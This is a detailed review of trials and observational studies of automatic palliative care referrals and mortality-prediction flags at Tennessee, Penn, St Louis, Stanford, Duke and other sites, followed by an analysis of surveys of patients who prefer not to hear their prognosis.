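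In this cluster trial, seven clinics used automatic referral throughout and eight continued with usual care. Doctors in both groups received reports comparing their referral rates with their peers', as they had for two years.

The "algorithm" was a fixed points score, not a model that had learned from past deaths. The online supplement, Parikh, Ferrell and Li's *Algorithm-based palliative care in patients with cancer* (2025), contains the whole formula:

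- **One point each:** bone metastases, other distant metastases, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a lung disease), heart failure, kidney disease, dementia, spinal cord compression, high distress, poor physical functioning, a positive depression screen, and age under 40 or over 70.
- **Two points each:** every emergency visit and every hospital stay in the previous 12 weeks.

The team started from national palliative care guidelines, then added and removed items at a meeting of clinicians and managers. They gave hospital use extra points partly because value-based care, which ties payment to quality and cost, was a priority for the practice. Patients needed two points to qualify if they had stage III cancer and one if they had stage IV. Stage IV usually means the cancer has spread to distant organs, which itself earned a point, so most stage IV patients would have qualified on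 their diagnosis alone.

The guidelines also list prognostic awareness, meaning whether patients understand how their illness is likely to go. The team included age and metastases in the score but left out prognostic awareness because they had no easy way to extract it from the record.

The score was simple, but it identified a very ill group. Within 24 weeks, 32% of these patients had died, compared with 35% of high-risk patients at Penn by the end of follow-up. This comparison somewhat overstates how well the score performed, because the Tennessee trial considered only advanced cancers, whereas Penn's model selected high-risk patients from people with all sorts of cancers.

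### What the referrals changed

In the clinics with automatic referral, 43.9% of patients completed a palliative care visit within 12 weeks, compared with 8.3% in the other clinics. Among patients who died, 6 of 92 (6.5%) with automatic referral had systemic therapy, here also including targeted drugs, in their last 14 days, compared with 14 of 87 (16.1%) without it. This was an exploratory outcome, and a difference of eight patients is only borderline evidence. Referral to hospice in the last three days of life was not reliably less common with automatic referral.

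Death rates were similar, at 31.1% with automatic referral and 32.7% without, so there was no sign that the referrals led many patients to give up treatment that was keeping them alive. However, the trial was too small to rule out a modest effect.

Quality of life did not differ at 24 weeks, and neither did patients' sense of being heard and understood. But only 38 patients with automatic referral and 40 without it completed the 24-week survey. In the clinics with automatic referral, the researchers surveyed only patients who had completed a palliative care visit, and compared them with a random sample of patients from the other clinics. The survey therefore left out anyone who found the nurse's call upsetting and declined the visit.

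Parikh and colleagues say that further analyses at 4 and 12 weeks also found no significant effects. But in one analysis in the supplement, patients with automatic referral did slightly worse on both measures at 12 weeks, and both differences were statistically significant. The difference in quality of life was about a third of a point on a 56-point scale, which is too small to matter much to a patient.

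Patients in treatment filled in distress and depression questionnaires on a tablet at their doctors' visits. Their answers contributed to the score the researchers used to decide whom to refer, but the researchers did not report whether distress rose or fell after the nurse called.

### Who refused, and why

The message to the doctor named the patient and listed the reasons for eligibility, followed by the sentence "If you agree with palliative care consultation, there is no need to reply." A doctor who disagreed had 48 hours to opt out and had to select a reason or write one. The sample message carries the names of the network's president and chief medical officer, which may have made disagreeing feel more awkward.

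Doctors let the referral stand for 265 of 296 patients (89.5%). Parikh and colleagues take this as a promising sign that doctors found the system acceptable. They may be right, but a doctor who never opened the message would also have been counted as accepting the referral.

The supplement reproduces the doctors' reasons for opting out. The most common, with 12 replies, was that the patient was doing too well. One patient had no sign of active cancer after more than ten years on a targeted drug, and another worked part time. These look like sensible corrections of a crude score. Doctors replied seven times that it was too early, and five doctors wanted to talk to the patient first. One of the five also worried about the patient "getting the wrong message with our treatment goals".

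Another seven replies concerned the patient's circumstances or the clinic's. One patient was blind and depended on a son for transport, and another didn't speak English. The nurse's script offered same-day visits as a convenience, but one doctor objected that the practice didn't get paid properly when patients saw oncology and palliative care on the same day.

Only a few replies suggest that the patient might not have wanted the conversation. One doctor didn't think the patient would want the service. Another wrote that the patient was angry and his wife anxious, and that a call would probably "provoke them further". An override can therefore protect a reluctant patient, but only if the doctor knows the patient is reluctant and answers the message in time.

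If the doctor didn't opt out, a nurse phoned the patient and followed a script. The nurse offered palliative care "to help improve your quality of life" and explained that the team would manage symptoms while the oncologist treated the illness. The first visit would last about an hour, and the patient could bring anyone they liked. If the patient asked about hospice, the nurse explained that palliative care didn't mean giving up treatment.

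If a patient asked whether the doctor had said something was wrong, the nurse following the script would acknowledge the worry and then say, "This service is actually available to all of our cancer patients." The nurse would add that the clinic was offering it because of factors such as a recent hospital visit, symptoms, distress or other health problems. That answer left out cancer spread and age, both of which earned points, so a patient who had qualified only because of bone metastases would not have heard the actual reason.

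The script also didn't include the score or a question about how much the patient wanted to know about the future. But it didn't require anyone to hear a prognosis, so a patient who wanted help with pain or nausea but no estimate of survival could reasonably say yes. The researchers did not record whether the palliative care clinician then brought up prognosis, or asked permission first.

Of the 265 patients whose referrals stood, 166 agreed to a visit and 99 did not. That is a refusal rate of 37%, far higher than the doctors' 10.5%. The main report says that only four patients gave reasons, two because their symptoms were under control and two because they already had too many visits. The supplement lists six:

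- having no active symptoms
- having an oncologist who was already managing the symptoms well
- wanting to discuss the referral with the oncologist first
- feeling overwhelmed by appointments
- already seeing a pain specialist
- not wanting to burden relatives with another trip

None of these patients said that they didn't want to hear about their prognosis. But more than 90 patients had no recorded reason, and the script didn't prompt them to mention this one. A patient who suspected that the visit might lead to a discussion of prognosis could decline without saying why. The 37% is therefore not an estimate of how many patients prefer not to know, and the true share could be higher or lower.

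The trial's review boards waived consent for the score and the referral because they considered the risk minimal, but patients had to give informed consent before answering the quality-of-life survey.

### Automatic consultations in hospital

A larger trial, led by Kate Courtright, tested the same kind of default on hospital wards. *A scalable strategy to increase inpatient palliative care* (Raeke 2024), written for Penn Medicine, describes the results. The stepped-wedge trial included more than 34,000 patients at 11 hospitals in eight states. The record system automatically ordered a palliative care consultation for eligible patients with COPD, dementia or kidney failure, and doctors could cancel the order. The trial selected patients by diagnosis and other criteria, without a mortality prediction model.

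The share of patients who had a consultation rose from 16.6% to 43.9%, and consultations happened 1.2 days sooner on average. Patients did not leave hospital any earlier overall. More of them went to hospice and more had a do-not-resuscitate order when they left, but the number of deaths in hospital did not change. Raeke suggests that the hospice discharges reflect more patient-centred care. Whether they do depends on whether the patients wanted hospice, which may be hard to establish for someone with advanced dementia.

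Doctors cancelled fewer than 10% of the orders, much as in Tennessee, and in both trials 43.9% of patients saw a specialist. The reasons the other patients did not see one may differ between the trials. Raeke suggests that the hospitals may not have had enough palliative care staff. In Tennessee, the medical director had arranged capacity for the extra patients, and a nurse asked each patient first. The Tennessee figures are therefore a better guide to how often patients decline.

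Penn researchers have since planned a $27.5 million trial of training and prompting ordinary hospital staff to provide palliative care themselves. This could help with the shortage of specialists, but it could also make the conversation harder to decline, since the patient would have no separate appointment to refuse.

The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital system, designed two trials that put a palliative care specialist between the software and the patient. *Improving time to palliative care review with predictive modeling* describes a stepped-wedge trial on cardiology, critical care and cancer wards, where an algorithm screened patients for possible palliative care needs. *Impact of a machine learning algorithm on time to palliative care* describes the primary care version, in which specialists reviewed the 40 highest-scoring patients each week and could "snooze" a patient for 90 days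 if a referral didn't seem appropriate. Their review makes it less likely that a crude score alone will lead to a phone call, but the specialist still works mainly from the chart, which may not record a patient's wish not to know.

The wider literature is small. A review, *Exploring the application of Artificial Intelligence in palliative care*, lists three randomised trials in which such systems did better than usual care. One found more conversations and less systemic therapy near the end of life, as at Penn. Another found more palliative care consultations and fewer readmissions, and the third concerned pain.

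### Whether patients wanted less chemotherapy

Chemotherapy in the last two weeks of life, which guidelines treat as a sign of poor care, fell in both the Penn and Tennessee trials. None of the cancer trials reports comparing what each patient wanted with the treatment they received, so the drop doesn't establish that care better matched patients' wishes. Manz and colleagues acknowledge that conversations are only a stand-in for care that matches patients' goals. They also cite an earlier randomised trial, mainly of training in the conversation guide, which reduced anxiety and depression but did not show that care matched patients' goals any better.

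The extra conversations may not explain the whole fall in late systemic therapy at Penn. The share of dying patients with a recorded conversation rose by about 12 percentage points, and before the reminders about 10% of dying patients had late systemic therapy. If the patients who had the extra conversations were typical, and the conversations prevented all late therapy among them, the overall rate would have fallen by only about 1.2 points, rather than the 2.9 points observed.

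The same calculation for Tennessee gives a similar result. Automatic referral led an extra 36% of patients to have a palliative care visit, and 16% of dying patients in the other clinics had late therapy. Even if every extra visit had prevented late therapy, the rate would have fallen by only about 6 points, but it fell by nearly 10.

These sums are rough. The extra conversations may have gone to the patients most likely to have late treatment, oncologists probably had some talks they didn't record, and with so few patients on late therapy some of the fall could be chance. But doctors may also have prescribed differently without any conversation, because a list or message had made them think about death. Parikh and colleagues suggest something close to this when they say that defaults aimed at clinicians may work best on decisions within an oncologist's control, such as ordering chemotherapy.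 If so, some patients had less chemotherapy because their doctors' expectations changed, regardless of what the patients wanted.

Many patients would have welcomed the change. Chemotherapy can make someone's last days miserable, and some people accept it only because they don't realise how little time they have. But the measure is calculated back from the date of death, which neither the doctor nor the patient knew when they decided on treatment. It also doesn't separate patients who chose to stop chemotherapy from those whose doctors stopped offering it.

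The later Penn trial gives some reason for caution. Of the patients who answered Takvorian and colleagues' questionnaire, 62% said they were willing to go through "everything" to potentially live longer. Some might have changed their minds after an honest talk about what chemotherapy could still do. For a patient who held to that answer, less treatment near death could mean that the doctor had spared them useless treatment or had overruled them, and both would count as an improvement in the trials.

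## Observational studies of predictions in use on hospital wards

When a model flags a patient on a hospital ward, the flag has to reach someone quickly, because many patients go home within a week and their doctor may have met them only that morning. Most of the evidence comes from hospitals that adopted a model and then compared flagged patients with similar patients from earlier months or at other hospitals. The number of recorded conversations usually rose far more than in the Penn clinics, though some of the rise was probably due to better record-keeping. There is little sign that patients' later care changed.

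### One hospital and its neighbours in St Louis

*Advanced Care Planning for Hospitalized Patients Following Clinician Notification of Patient Mortality* (Chi, Kim and colleagues, 2023) describes a study at a 425-bed community hospital in St Louis, Missouri, from January to July 2021. On weekdays a model estimated the risk that patients on their second day in hospital would die there, die within 30 days or leave for hospice. A member of the research team read the patients' charts the same day and enrolled up to four people, starting with those at the highest estimated risk. The team then sent each enrolled patient's physician a chat message about the elevated risk, with multiple-choice replies that encouraged a serious illness conversation. The physicians had no special training in these conversations.

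To estimate what would have happened without the messages, the researchers looked for similar patients at three nearby hospitals in the same health system. Few pairs of patients have the same age, sex, race, Covid status and list of illnesses, so the researchers combined these characteristics into a propensity score, the estimated chance that a patient with them would be in the group whose doctors got messages. They could then pair each of the 168 patients in that group with a patient at one of the other hospitals who had a similar score.

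Matching can't correct for a hospital that was better at these discussions all along. The researchers therefore also matched patients from the second half of 2020, before the messages began, and used a method called difference-in-differences to compare how much each group of hospitals had changed.

| Patients with a documented goals-of-care discussion | Before the messages | After they began |
|---|---|---|
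| Hospital with messages | 15 of 94 (16%) | 100 of 168 (60%) |
| Neighbouring hospitals | 12 of 107 (11%) | 27 of 168 (16%) |

The discussion rate rose by about 44 percentage points at the hospital with messages and by 5 at its neighbours, a difference of about 39 points. The odds rose 7.7-fold and 1.5-fold respectively, and the ratio of these increases is the published odds ratio of 5.11, with a plausible range of 1.9 to 13.4. Chi and colleagues say this means patients were five times more likely to have a discussion, which is too strong, because the rate at the hospital with messages rose less than fourfold, from 16% to 60%.

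The method assumes that all the hospitals would have changed by the same amount without the messages. With data from only one earlier period, nobody can check whether they had been changing at the same rate before the messages began. The pandemic makes the assumption less plausible. One of the neighbouring hospitals offered palliative care consultations only by telemedicine for part of the study, which may have reduced the number of consultations there.

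Discussions also happened earlier in the hospital stay, but no other outcome changed by a statistically significant amount in this analysis. The other outcomes included length of stay, deaths within 30 days, readmissions, emergency visits, changes in code status, hospice referral, hospice enrolment and palliative care notes.

The study was too small to give precise estimates for several of these outcomes. Palliative care notes went from 5% of patients to 29% at the hospital with messages, and from 1% to 4% at its neighbours. The analysis compared ratios, and the neighbours' ratio depended on a single patient in the earlier period, so the estimate was very imprecise even though the difference looks real. The estimate for deaths was compatible with either a large fall in the odds or a near doubling.

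Like Epic's index, the scores would have been a poor guide to what to tell a patient. They averaged 0.44 among the 168 patients whose doctors got messages, but only 11 of those patients died within 30 days of admission. The predicted outcome included discharge to hospice as well as death, and the team had left out many of the sickest patients.

### The St Louis programme grows

The health system, BJC HealthCare, extended the programme to eight of its ten adult hospitals. *Improving End-of-Life Care through AI-Based Clinical Decision Support* (Saleska, Moore and colleagues, 2025) covers the four years to the end of 2024. By then the programme included training for more than 300 clinicians and extra palliative care capacity, and had identified 13,976 patients as candidates for a discussion.

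Doctors replied to 93% of the messages. When the patient had no earlier discussion on record, 54% of the doctors who replied chose to start one, 24% asked the palliative care team to do it, and 22% chose neither. Engagement was much higher than at Penn, where most high-risk patients still had no recorded conversation. This may be largely because a person sent the messages.

The share of all hospital stays with a documented discussion rose from 1.2% in 2021 to 6.7% in 2024, or roughly 11,000 stays that year. Unless most of the 13,976 candidates came in 2024, many of that year's discussions were with patients the programme hadn't picked out. Training probably helped, and a general change in habits may have too, as at Penn.

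Much of the growth seems to have come by 2023. In *Implementation of Machine Learning for High Mortality Risk Hospitalized Patients*, Paget, Jorgensen and colleagues give interim figures showing that the share of the programme's admissions with a planning note rose from 3.15% in early 2022 to 6.8% in the third quarter of 2023. They also report that 8.65% of patients in the programme later went to intensive care, compared with 14.2% of all patients at the participating hospitals. This comparison isn't informative if the programme still left out people who were already in intensive care, as the original study did.

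The 2025 report describes a 32% fall in the Vizient Mortality Index, which divides the number of deaths by the number expected for patients that ill. This does not show that the programme prevented a third of the deaths that would otherwise have occurred, because the report has no comparison hospitals and its starting year, 2021, was a pandemic year in which the programme was already running.

The index can also fall without anyone living longer. Stanford Medicine, which also reports a Vizient index, describes it as a measure of inpatient mortality. If St Louis used the same measure, a patient who left for hospice and died there a week later would not have counted as a death. The index also falls when staff record patients' illnesses more fully, because this raises the expected number of deaths.

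Hospice use did rise, according to Nathan Moore, a co-author of all three St Louis reports. In *How BJC HealthCare Got Better at Advanced Care Planning Discussions*, he told Healthcare Innovation that hospice use in the system's accountable care organisation (a group of providers rewarded for controlling costs) had reached the national average for the first time. He recommended hospice use as a measure partly because boards and hospital leaders understand the difference in cost. Fierce Healthcare's *Mass General Brigham pilot AI helped optimize palliative care utilization* reports that the Boston hospital system also hopes to reduce medical spending with its own programme. Many patients prefer hospice, and saving money doesn't make the conversations wrong. But a hospital that saves money when patients choose less treatment needs better evidence than hospice use to show that patients got what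 they wanted.

### Stanford's flag without a percentage

In St Louis, a person had to pass on the prediction, while staff on Stanford's general medicine wards all saw the same yes-or-no mark. According to Li and colleagues, Stanford left out the percentage both because of the concern about calibration and because staff didn't need a number to agree on what to do next.

Physicians often complained that they already knew what the model predicted. They were frequently right, but they still hadn't had the conversation with the patient. The designers therefore cared more about whether someone acted on the prediction than about whether staff agreed with it. A percentage might have led the team to argue about the figure.

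The same group's alert for patients who might deteriorate within hours gave the risk as "greater than 20%", but the mark for predicted death came with no number, only a prompt to document advance care planning.

Hiding the percentage from doctors partly protects a patient who doesn't want an estimate, because a doctor can't accidentally reveal a figure they have never seen. But a patient who asks for the figure can't get it from the doctor on the ward.

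Stanford recalculated the scores every day because a patient's condition, and whether a conversation made sense, could change during a stay. The designers first wanted doctors and other staff to meet briefly before anyone began the conversation, but they dropped the meeting because staff didn't have time and planning was less urgent than most of their work. Instead, whoever started a section of the conversation guide messaged the others afterward.

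This arrangement could suit a patient who would rather not hear an estimate, because only physicians discussed prognosis. An occupational therapist can ask which abilities a patient couldn't imagine living without and not discuss how long she might live. One therapist told the researchers the conversation gave her "a good understanding of who the patient is as a human being".

The drawback is that more people see the mark, and none of them has to find out first what the patient wants to hear.

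Between July 2020 and January 2022, staff met their 10% target for the 2,627 flagged stays, and someone other than a physician contributed to 42% of the completed conversations. These figures have no comparison group. But training alone had not been enough in an early cancer clinic pilot, where Stanford Medicine reports that planning rates stayed low despite a programme to train 800 clinicians.

Before the launch, the team ran a simulation that allowed for staff capacity and patients' preferences, since both limit how many flags lead to a conversation. Designers of these systems rarely consider patients' reluctance.

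### Duke's cancer ward

The largest rise in documented planning conversations was on a ward for patients with solid tumours at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina. Patel, Mara and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning for Targeted Advance Care Planning in Cancer Patients*, compared 88 high-risk patients from 2019 with 77 from the year after the hospital introduced email notifications. The share with a documented conversation rose from 2.3% to 80.5%.

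A quality improvement specialist checked each flagged patient and emailed the attending doctor, the nurse manager, case managers, a pharmacist and documentation staff. The email asked doctors to reply if a conversation would be inappropriate, which gave them a way to spare a reluctant patient from it. The published results don't include a count of those replies.

Hospice referrals, intensive care, length of stay, readmissions and deaths did not differ significantly between the two groups. The share of patients who switched from full resuscitation to a do-not-resuscitate order was 27.3% in both.

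That last figure suggests the 2019 count missed many conversations. In that group, 24 patients changed their code status, but only two of the 88 had a planning note. Doctors don't usually change a code status without talking to the patient or family, so at least 22 patients probably had a discussion that the researchers didn't count. Even the ward's palliative care specialists, whose job includes these conversations, had notes for just 2 of their 49 patients. The emails clearly changed what staff wrote down, but it is much less certain how far they changed what staff said to patients.

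The St Louis result is more trustworthy on this point because the researchers searched ordinary notes as well as templates. But they counted any documented discussion of code status, so a brief exchange about resuscitation could count as much as an hour-long conversation about a patient's fears.

Jessica Ma, the Duke study's senior author, suggested in Kusterbeck's *Advance Care Planning Boosted with Machine Learning Models* (2025) that poor conversations or poor notes might explain why care didn't change. The timing of the predictions might also explain it, because nearly half of the patients in the later group died within 30 days of leaving hospital, and there may have been few decisions left to influence.

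Every notification led to a note for the first three and a half months, but by August 2021 only 44% did. The study period ended when Duke automated the notifications, so the 80.5% figure comes from a period when a person checked each case. Patel, Mara and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the prediction from that of the email.

### A misleading comparison on Duke's general wards

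*Quality Improvement Study Using a Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction Model* (Walter, Ma and colleagues, 2024) covered 479 hospital stays on Duke's general medicine wards. After adjustment, documented planning rose from 6.0% to 56.5%. Clinicians received an average of only 4.3 notifications each, which may have kept them from ignoring the notifications. Of the 41 clinicians surveyed, 20 replied, and 19 of those thought the system picked the right patients.

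Patients with a planning note were more likely to go to hospice than those without one (22.2% compared with 12.6%). The conversations may not explain this difference, because among all the high-risk patients, the share discharged to hospice was 16.2% before the notifications and 13.8% afterward, when far more people had notes.

More likely, doctors chose to talk with the patients who seemed sickest, as Walter and colleagues suspect. Patients with notes also had longer stays. The small fall in hospice use isn't good evidence of harm either, because the researchers excluded patients with comfort care directives only in the later period.

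### A small pilot and a withdrawn model

Doctors can agree with a prediction and still not act on it. *Using Electronic Health Record Mortality Data to Promote Goals-of-Care Discussions* (2024) reports a pilot at Indiana University that compared 42 earlier patients with 42 whose hospitalists (doctors who work only on hospital wards) received a risk message. The hospitalists agreed that all 42 patients in the message group were at risk of dying within 30 days, but planned a discussion or a palliative care consultation for only nine. This may be because they rated 17 of the patients as being at mild risk.

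The comparison group had four such plans. The paper gives a p-value below 0.001 for this difference, meaning that chance would almost never produce it. That can't be right for nine against four out of 42. A standard chi-square test gives about 0.13, so chance is a reasonable explanation. The researchers also acknowledge a possible Hawthorne effect, in which people change their behaviour because they know someone is studying them.

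Results were worse at the University of Missouri. *A Machine Learning-Based Clinical Decision Support System to Improve End-of-Life Care* (2025) describes alerts that the hospital introduced in a medical intensive care unit and then extended to all wards. The researchers used an interrupted time series, which checks whether a trend changes when a new system starts. Advance directives improved at first, but this followed a steep decline. Palliative care consultations and do-not-resuscitate orders did not improve. The model ranked patients much less accurately than it had in development, and the hospital withdrew it after 16 months.

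The Missouri result helps balance the published evidence, because hospitals have less reason to write up a system that failed. The successful projects at St Louis and Duke also had staff who were keen to run them and had time to check charts. Saleska and colleagues name a dedicated person to manage the messages and enough palliative care staff as key to their programme. A hospital that bought only the software would be unlikely to get the same results.

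Newer projects don't yet fill the gap. The Mayo Clinic and the company Bayesian Health have built a tool to find unmet palliative care needs, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Mayo Clinic, Bayesian Health Develop Solution to Expand Palliative Care Access*, but the announcement doesn't test the tool's effects. Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) developed a mortality prediction model at the National Cancer Centre Singapore, but *Towards proactive palliative care in oncology* is a development study, so it can't show how doctors or patients would respond to a flag.

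### Who was left out

The ward studies excluded patients for many reasons.

| Setting | Planning already under way | Other main exclusions | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| St Louis | Recorded planning or goals-of-care discussion, limits on resuscitation, palliative care or hospice order | Intensive care, surgery, recent transplant, imminent discharge, earlier enrolment | Chi and colleagues |
| Duke cancer ward | None listed | Early intensive care, Covid, discharge or transfer before the email | Patel, Mara and colleagues |
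| Duke general wards | Recent planning note or comfort care directive, in the later period only | Early intensive care, observation stays, discharge before screening | Walter and colleagues |
| Indiana | Discussion or palliative care consultation at the previous hospital, with no change of plan since | Direct admission to intensive care, death within 24 hours, no capacity and no surrogate | *Using Electronic Health Record Mortality Data to Promote Goals-of-Care Discussions* |

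None of these studies lists a patient's wish not to know as a reason for exclusion. At Indiana, the hospitalists gave verbal consent before the pilot began, but the review board waived the consent requirement for patients.

The exclusions may even work against people who avoid the subject. The St Louis study left patients off the list if their records had a note of a conversation about dying, so patients who had changed the subject every time still qualified. It did enroll each person only once, though.

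Staff at St Louis and Duke already checked flagged patients before contacting a doctor. They could also have looked for a recorded wish not to discuss prognosis with little extra work, but this would have helped only if someone had asked the patient earlier and written down the answer.

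## Surveys of patients who do not want a prognosis

A doctor can't tell from a mortality model's flag whether the patient wants to hear the prediction. The fullest evidence on how many patients would rather not know comes from PROSPECT, a survey of 524 people with advanced cancer at seven Dutch hospitals between September 2019 and June 2021. *Characteristics of patients with advanced cancer preferring not to know prognosis* (van der Velden, van Laarhoven and colleagues, 2022) reports that 25% did not want a general estimate of their life expectancy and 31% did not want to know their risk of dying within a year.

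Surveys of other groups have found that anywhere from 6% to 59% of people do not want a prognosis. Much of that variation comes from differences in the questions and in the people surveyed, so no single figure applies to every patient flagged by a mortality model.

### Who declined in the Dutch survey

Oncologists enrolled patients who had incurable cancers with a median survival of a year or less, but did not tell them about this criterion. The patients answered yes or no to four questions that began "Are you a person who wants to know". One was about life expectancy, and the others were about the chance of dying from the cancer within five years, two years and one year. More patients said no as the period got shorter.

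The patients also rated reasons for wanting limited information, from 1 (never applies) to 5 (always applies). Those who declined the one-year risk rated staying optimistic highest, at 3.4, compared with 2.3 among the other patients. Avoiding frightening information came next, at 2.5 compared with 1.8. Few patients in either group worried about being a burden to the doctor.

The patients who declined scored slightly lower than the others on a test of general anxiety and reported a better quality of life. They also had more "fighting spirit", which the researchers measured with statements such as "I am determined to beat this disease". Age, religion and a general habit of avoiding difficult situations made no reliable difference to whether patients declined.

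On average, these patients agreed even more with reasons for wanting complete information, such as a sense of control. Van der Velden and colleagues interpret this as ambivalence. They may be right, but the reasons concerned information about the disease and treatment in general, and a patient can, without contradiction, want to know every detail of a treatment but not the chance of dying within the year.

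| Patients | Did not want the one-year risk |
|---|---|
| Men | 25.4% |
| Women | 37.1% |
| No current systemic treatment | 22.3% |
| First line of treatment | 29.1% |
| Second line | 38.8% |
| Third line or later | 43.9% |
| Thought death within a year very or extremely unlikely | 44.8% |
| Thought it unlikely | 24.1% |
| Thought it possible | 31.0% |
| Thought it likely | 22.5% |
| Thought it very or extremely likely | 20.4% |

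After adjustment for treatment and fighting spirit, women's odds of declining a prognosis were 1.67 times men's. The women in the survey had less education and were less confident with numbers than the men, which may explain part of the difference. Most women still wanted a prognosis, so sex is a poor predictor of a patient's wishes.

Patients on a third line of treatment had about twice the odds of declining an estimate as patients on a first line. They are probably also more likely to be flagged by a mortality prediction model, because patients usually start a new line when the previous one has stopped working. The share of flagged cancer patients who don't want an estimate could therefore be higher than 31%.

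Patients who thought they were very unlikely to die within the year were more than twice as likely to decline a prognosis as those who thought death very likely. Perhaps people who avoid prognoses stay optimistic, or perhaps people who feel well see no need for one. The survey measured expectations and preferences at the same time, so it can't show which came first. The final statistical model kept sex, treatment line and fighting spirit, but not patients' expectations of death. Still, a doctor might think that the patients who most often declined an estimate have the greatest need for the conversation, because the estimate would surprise them most.

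### Doctors' guesses

The researchers asked each patient's doctor whether the patient wanted to know the one-year risk. The doctor's answer matched the patient's in 285 of 518 cases (55%).

Some of that agreement would have happened by chance. Kappa is a measure that corrects for this. It is 0 when two sets of answers agree no more than chance would produce, and 1 when they agree perfectly. The doctors thought that 45% of the patients didn't want to know, and 31% of the patients said they didn't. If the doctors had assigned their guesses at random, doctor and patient would both have said no in about 14% of cases (0.45 × 0.31) and both yes in about 38% (0.55 × 0.69). Chance alone would therefore have produced about 52% agreement. Kappa divides the actual gain over chance by the largest possible gain:

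(0.550 − 0.518) ÷ (1 − 0.518) ≈ 0.07

The doctors' opinions were almost useless for identifying reluctant patients. Reluctance was found in 35% of the patients whom doctors thought reluctant and 28% of those whom doctors thought wanted to know.

This may be slightly unfair to the doctors, who could not answer "I don't know" and in some cases shared the patient's care with colleagues. But it is a problem for any system that relies on an override to protect reluctant patients. If the doctors in the Tennessee trial judged no better than the Dutch doctors, they would have missed many reluctant patients and cancelled visits that other patients would have welcomed.

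### How the question changes the answer

*Discussing life expectancy with surgical patients* (Clarke, Kennedy and MacDonagh, 2008) questioned 120 people aged 50 to 90 at surgical and urology clinics in south-west England, whatever their diagnosis. *Anticancer Treatment Goals and Prognostic Misperceptions among Advanced Cancer Outpatients* (Paiva, Teixeira and colleagues, 2022) interviewed 90 Brazilians with incurable cancer straight after an appointment about their worsening disease.

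Two surveys asked about imagined illnesses. Miyata, Tachimori and colleagues (2004), in *Disclosure of cancer diagnosis and prognosis*, received 246 replies from Tokyo voters in their forties and fifties, who imagined that a doctor had found they had terminal cancer. Schoenborn, Janssen and colleagues (2018), in *Older Adults' Preferences for Discussing Long-Term Life Expectancy*, asked 878 Americans aged 65 or over to imagine being seriously ill but not about to die.

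| People asked | Information offered | Declined | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo public | Expected length of survival | 6% | Miyata and colleagues |
| Brazilian cancer outpatients | Prognosis, including the chance of cure | 11% | Paiva and colleagues |
| Dutch patients with advanced cancer | Life expectancy | 25% | Van der Velden and colleagues |
| Dutch patients with advanced cancer | Risk of dying within a year | 31% | Van der Velden and colleagues |
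| English surgical outpatients | Chance of surviving ten years | 36% | Clarke and colleagues |
| English surgical outpatients | Life expectancy | 42% | Clarke and colleagues |
| Older Americans | A talk about how long they might live | 59% | Schoenborn and colleagues |

Whether patients want a prognosis can depend on its form. In the English clinics, 6% of patients wanted to know their chance of surviving ten years but not their life expectancy. Clarke and colleagues suggest that patients may have taken life expectancy as a definite end point. Some who declined said they were afraid or would feel that time was running out. Many patients also found the figures hard to interpret, and only 20% correctly answered all five questions about what a 70% chance of being alive in ten years means.

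Whether people want to discuss prognosis also depends on how long the patient has left. Schoenborn and colleagues asked each person a series of yes-or-no questions about an imagined patient with between one month and 20 years to live. Most people (55.8%) wanted the discussion only if the patient had less than two years left, and 16.5% didn't want it even if the patient had one month left.

This seems to conflict with the Dutch survey, where patients were less willing to hear their one-year risk than their five-year risk. But the Dutch survey changed only the period in the question, not the patients' illness, whereas the Americans imagined being closer to death. People may be less willing to hear their risk over a shorter period but still want a prognosis when they are close to death. That would also fit the low refusal rate among Dutch patients who expected to die within the year.

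Among the Americans, people who had discussed a loved one's life expectancy had about four times the odds of wanting the discussion, and those who believed doctors could predict life expectancy accurately had about three times the odds. But in *Older adults' beliefs about physician-estimated life expectancy*, most of a group of healthy older adults doubted that their doctors could estimate life expectancy correctly, and most still wanted to discuss it.

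The Brazilian figure of 11% is probably too low, because Paiva and colleagues excluded anyone who had openly said they didn't want to talk about prognosis. Also, 73% of the patients put their chance of cure above 50%, while their oncologists nearly always put it at zero, so many who said they wanted a prognosis may have been expecting good news.

Surveys can also miss reluctant people because they don't take part. In *Cancer patients' willingness to answer survey questions about life expectancy*, only half of the eligible patients were willing to answer the questions. The response rate in the Dutch survey was 62%. If everyone who didn't respond would also have declined the one-year risk, the true share would be about 57% instead of 31%. That is an extreme assumption, because people skip surveys for many reasons, but 31% is probably an underestimate.

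### Wanting part of a prognosis

Yes-or-no questions can't identify the many people who want some information about their prognosis, or want all of it but later. Miyata and colleagues offered four answers about expected survival. Half of the Tokyo respondents wanted general information without details, 32% wanted full information immediately, 11% wanted full information but not immediately, and 6% wanted none. If the researchers had asked only whether people wanted full information immediately, they could have reported that 68% did not.

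In Brazil, 28 of the 78 patients who wanted a prognosis wanted only a general idea. When asked how the oncologist should explain it, 45% of patients chose realism with an effort to maintain hope, and 17% chose a focus only on hope.

Patients who ask to be told everything about their condition may not want an estimate of how long they will live. Lewis, Hammill and colleagues (2023), in *Delivering Prognostic News to Older People with Chronic Disease*, surveyed 139 people on the wards of two Sydney hospitals. When asked how much they wanted to know about their condition and how it would develop, 71% chose everything. But when they picked topics from a list, fewer than half picked survival time. So at least a fifth must have chosen "everything" but not survival time.

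In *Feasibility of Patient- and Caregiver-Reported Outcome Measures in Incurable Cancer*, 2 of 72 patients preferred not to hear a lot of details about their diagnosis and treatment. Another 17 wanted details only in certain situations, such as after an abnormal test result or when they had to choose a treatment.

Engelhardt, Hackert and colleagues (2026), in *An Information Tool Incorporating Real-World Outcome Data*, heard something similar from Dutch women with metastatic breast cancer. Some wanted figures only on request, or when their disease had progressed and they needed to decide what to do. A model may flag a patient months before or after she faces such a decision.

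Some of the women had good reasons to be wary of averages. One had done well for years on a drug that, as she understood it, held back the disease for four months on average. She said she might not have started it if she had seen that figure beforehand. Others found such figures too confronting. One said, "I do not want to think I only have a year left."

Avoiding figures can also make it harder for patients to act on their own priorities. A patient in *Medical information and decision-making in palliative cancer* might have continued chemotherapy if it had an 80% chance of working, but not if the chance was lower. Such a patient would need an estimate of that chance to decide, but could still decline a separate estimate of survival.

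Van der Velden and colleagues suggest that doctors could ask patients what they would want if they got worse, without estimating whether or when that will happen. This would let doctors learn the wishes of many patients who don't want a prognosis.

### Telling the family instead

Some patients who don't want to hear a prediction would like their doctor to tell a relative. An 83-year-old woman in the Sydney survey didn't want all the details herself but said that "the kids want to know".

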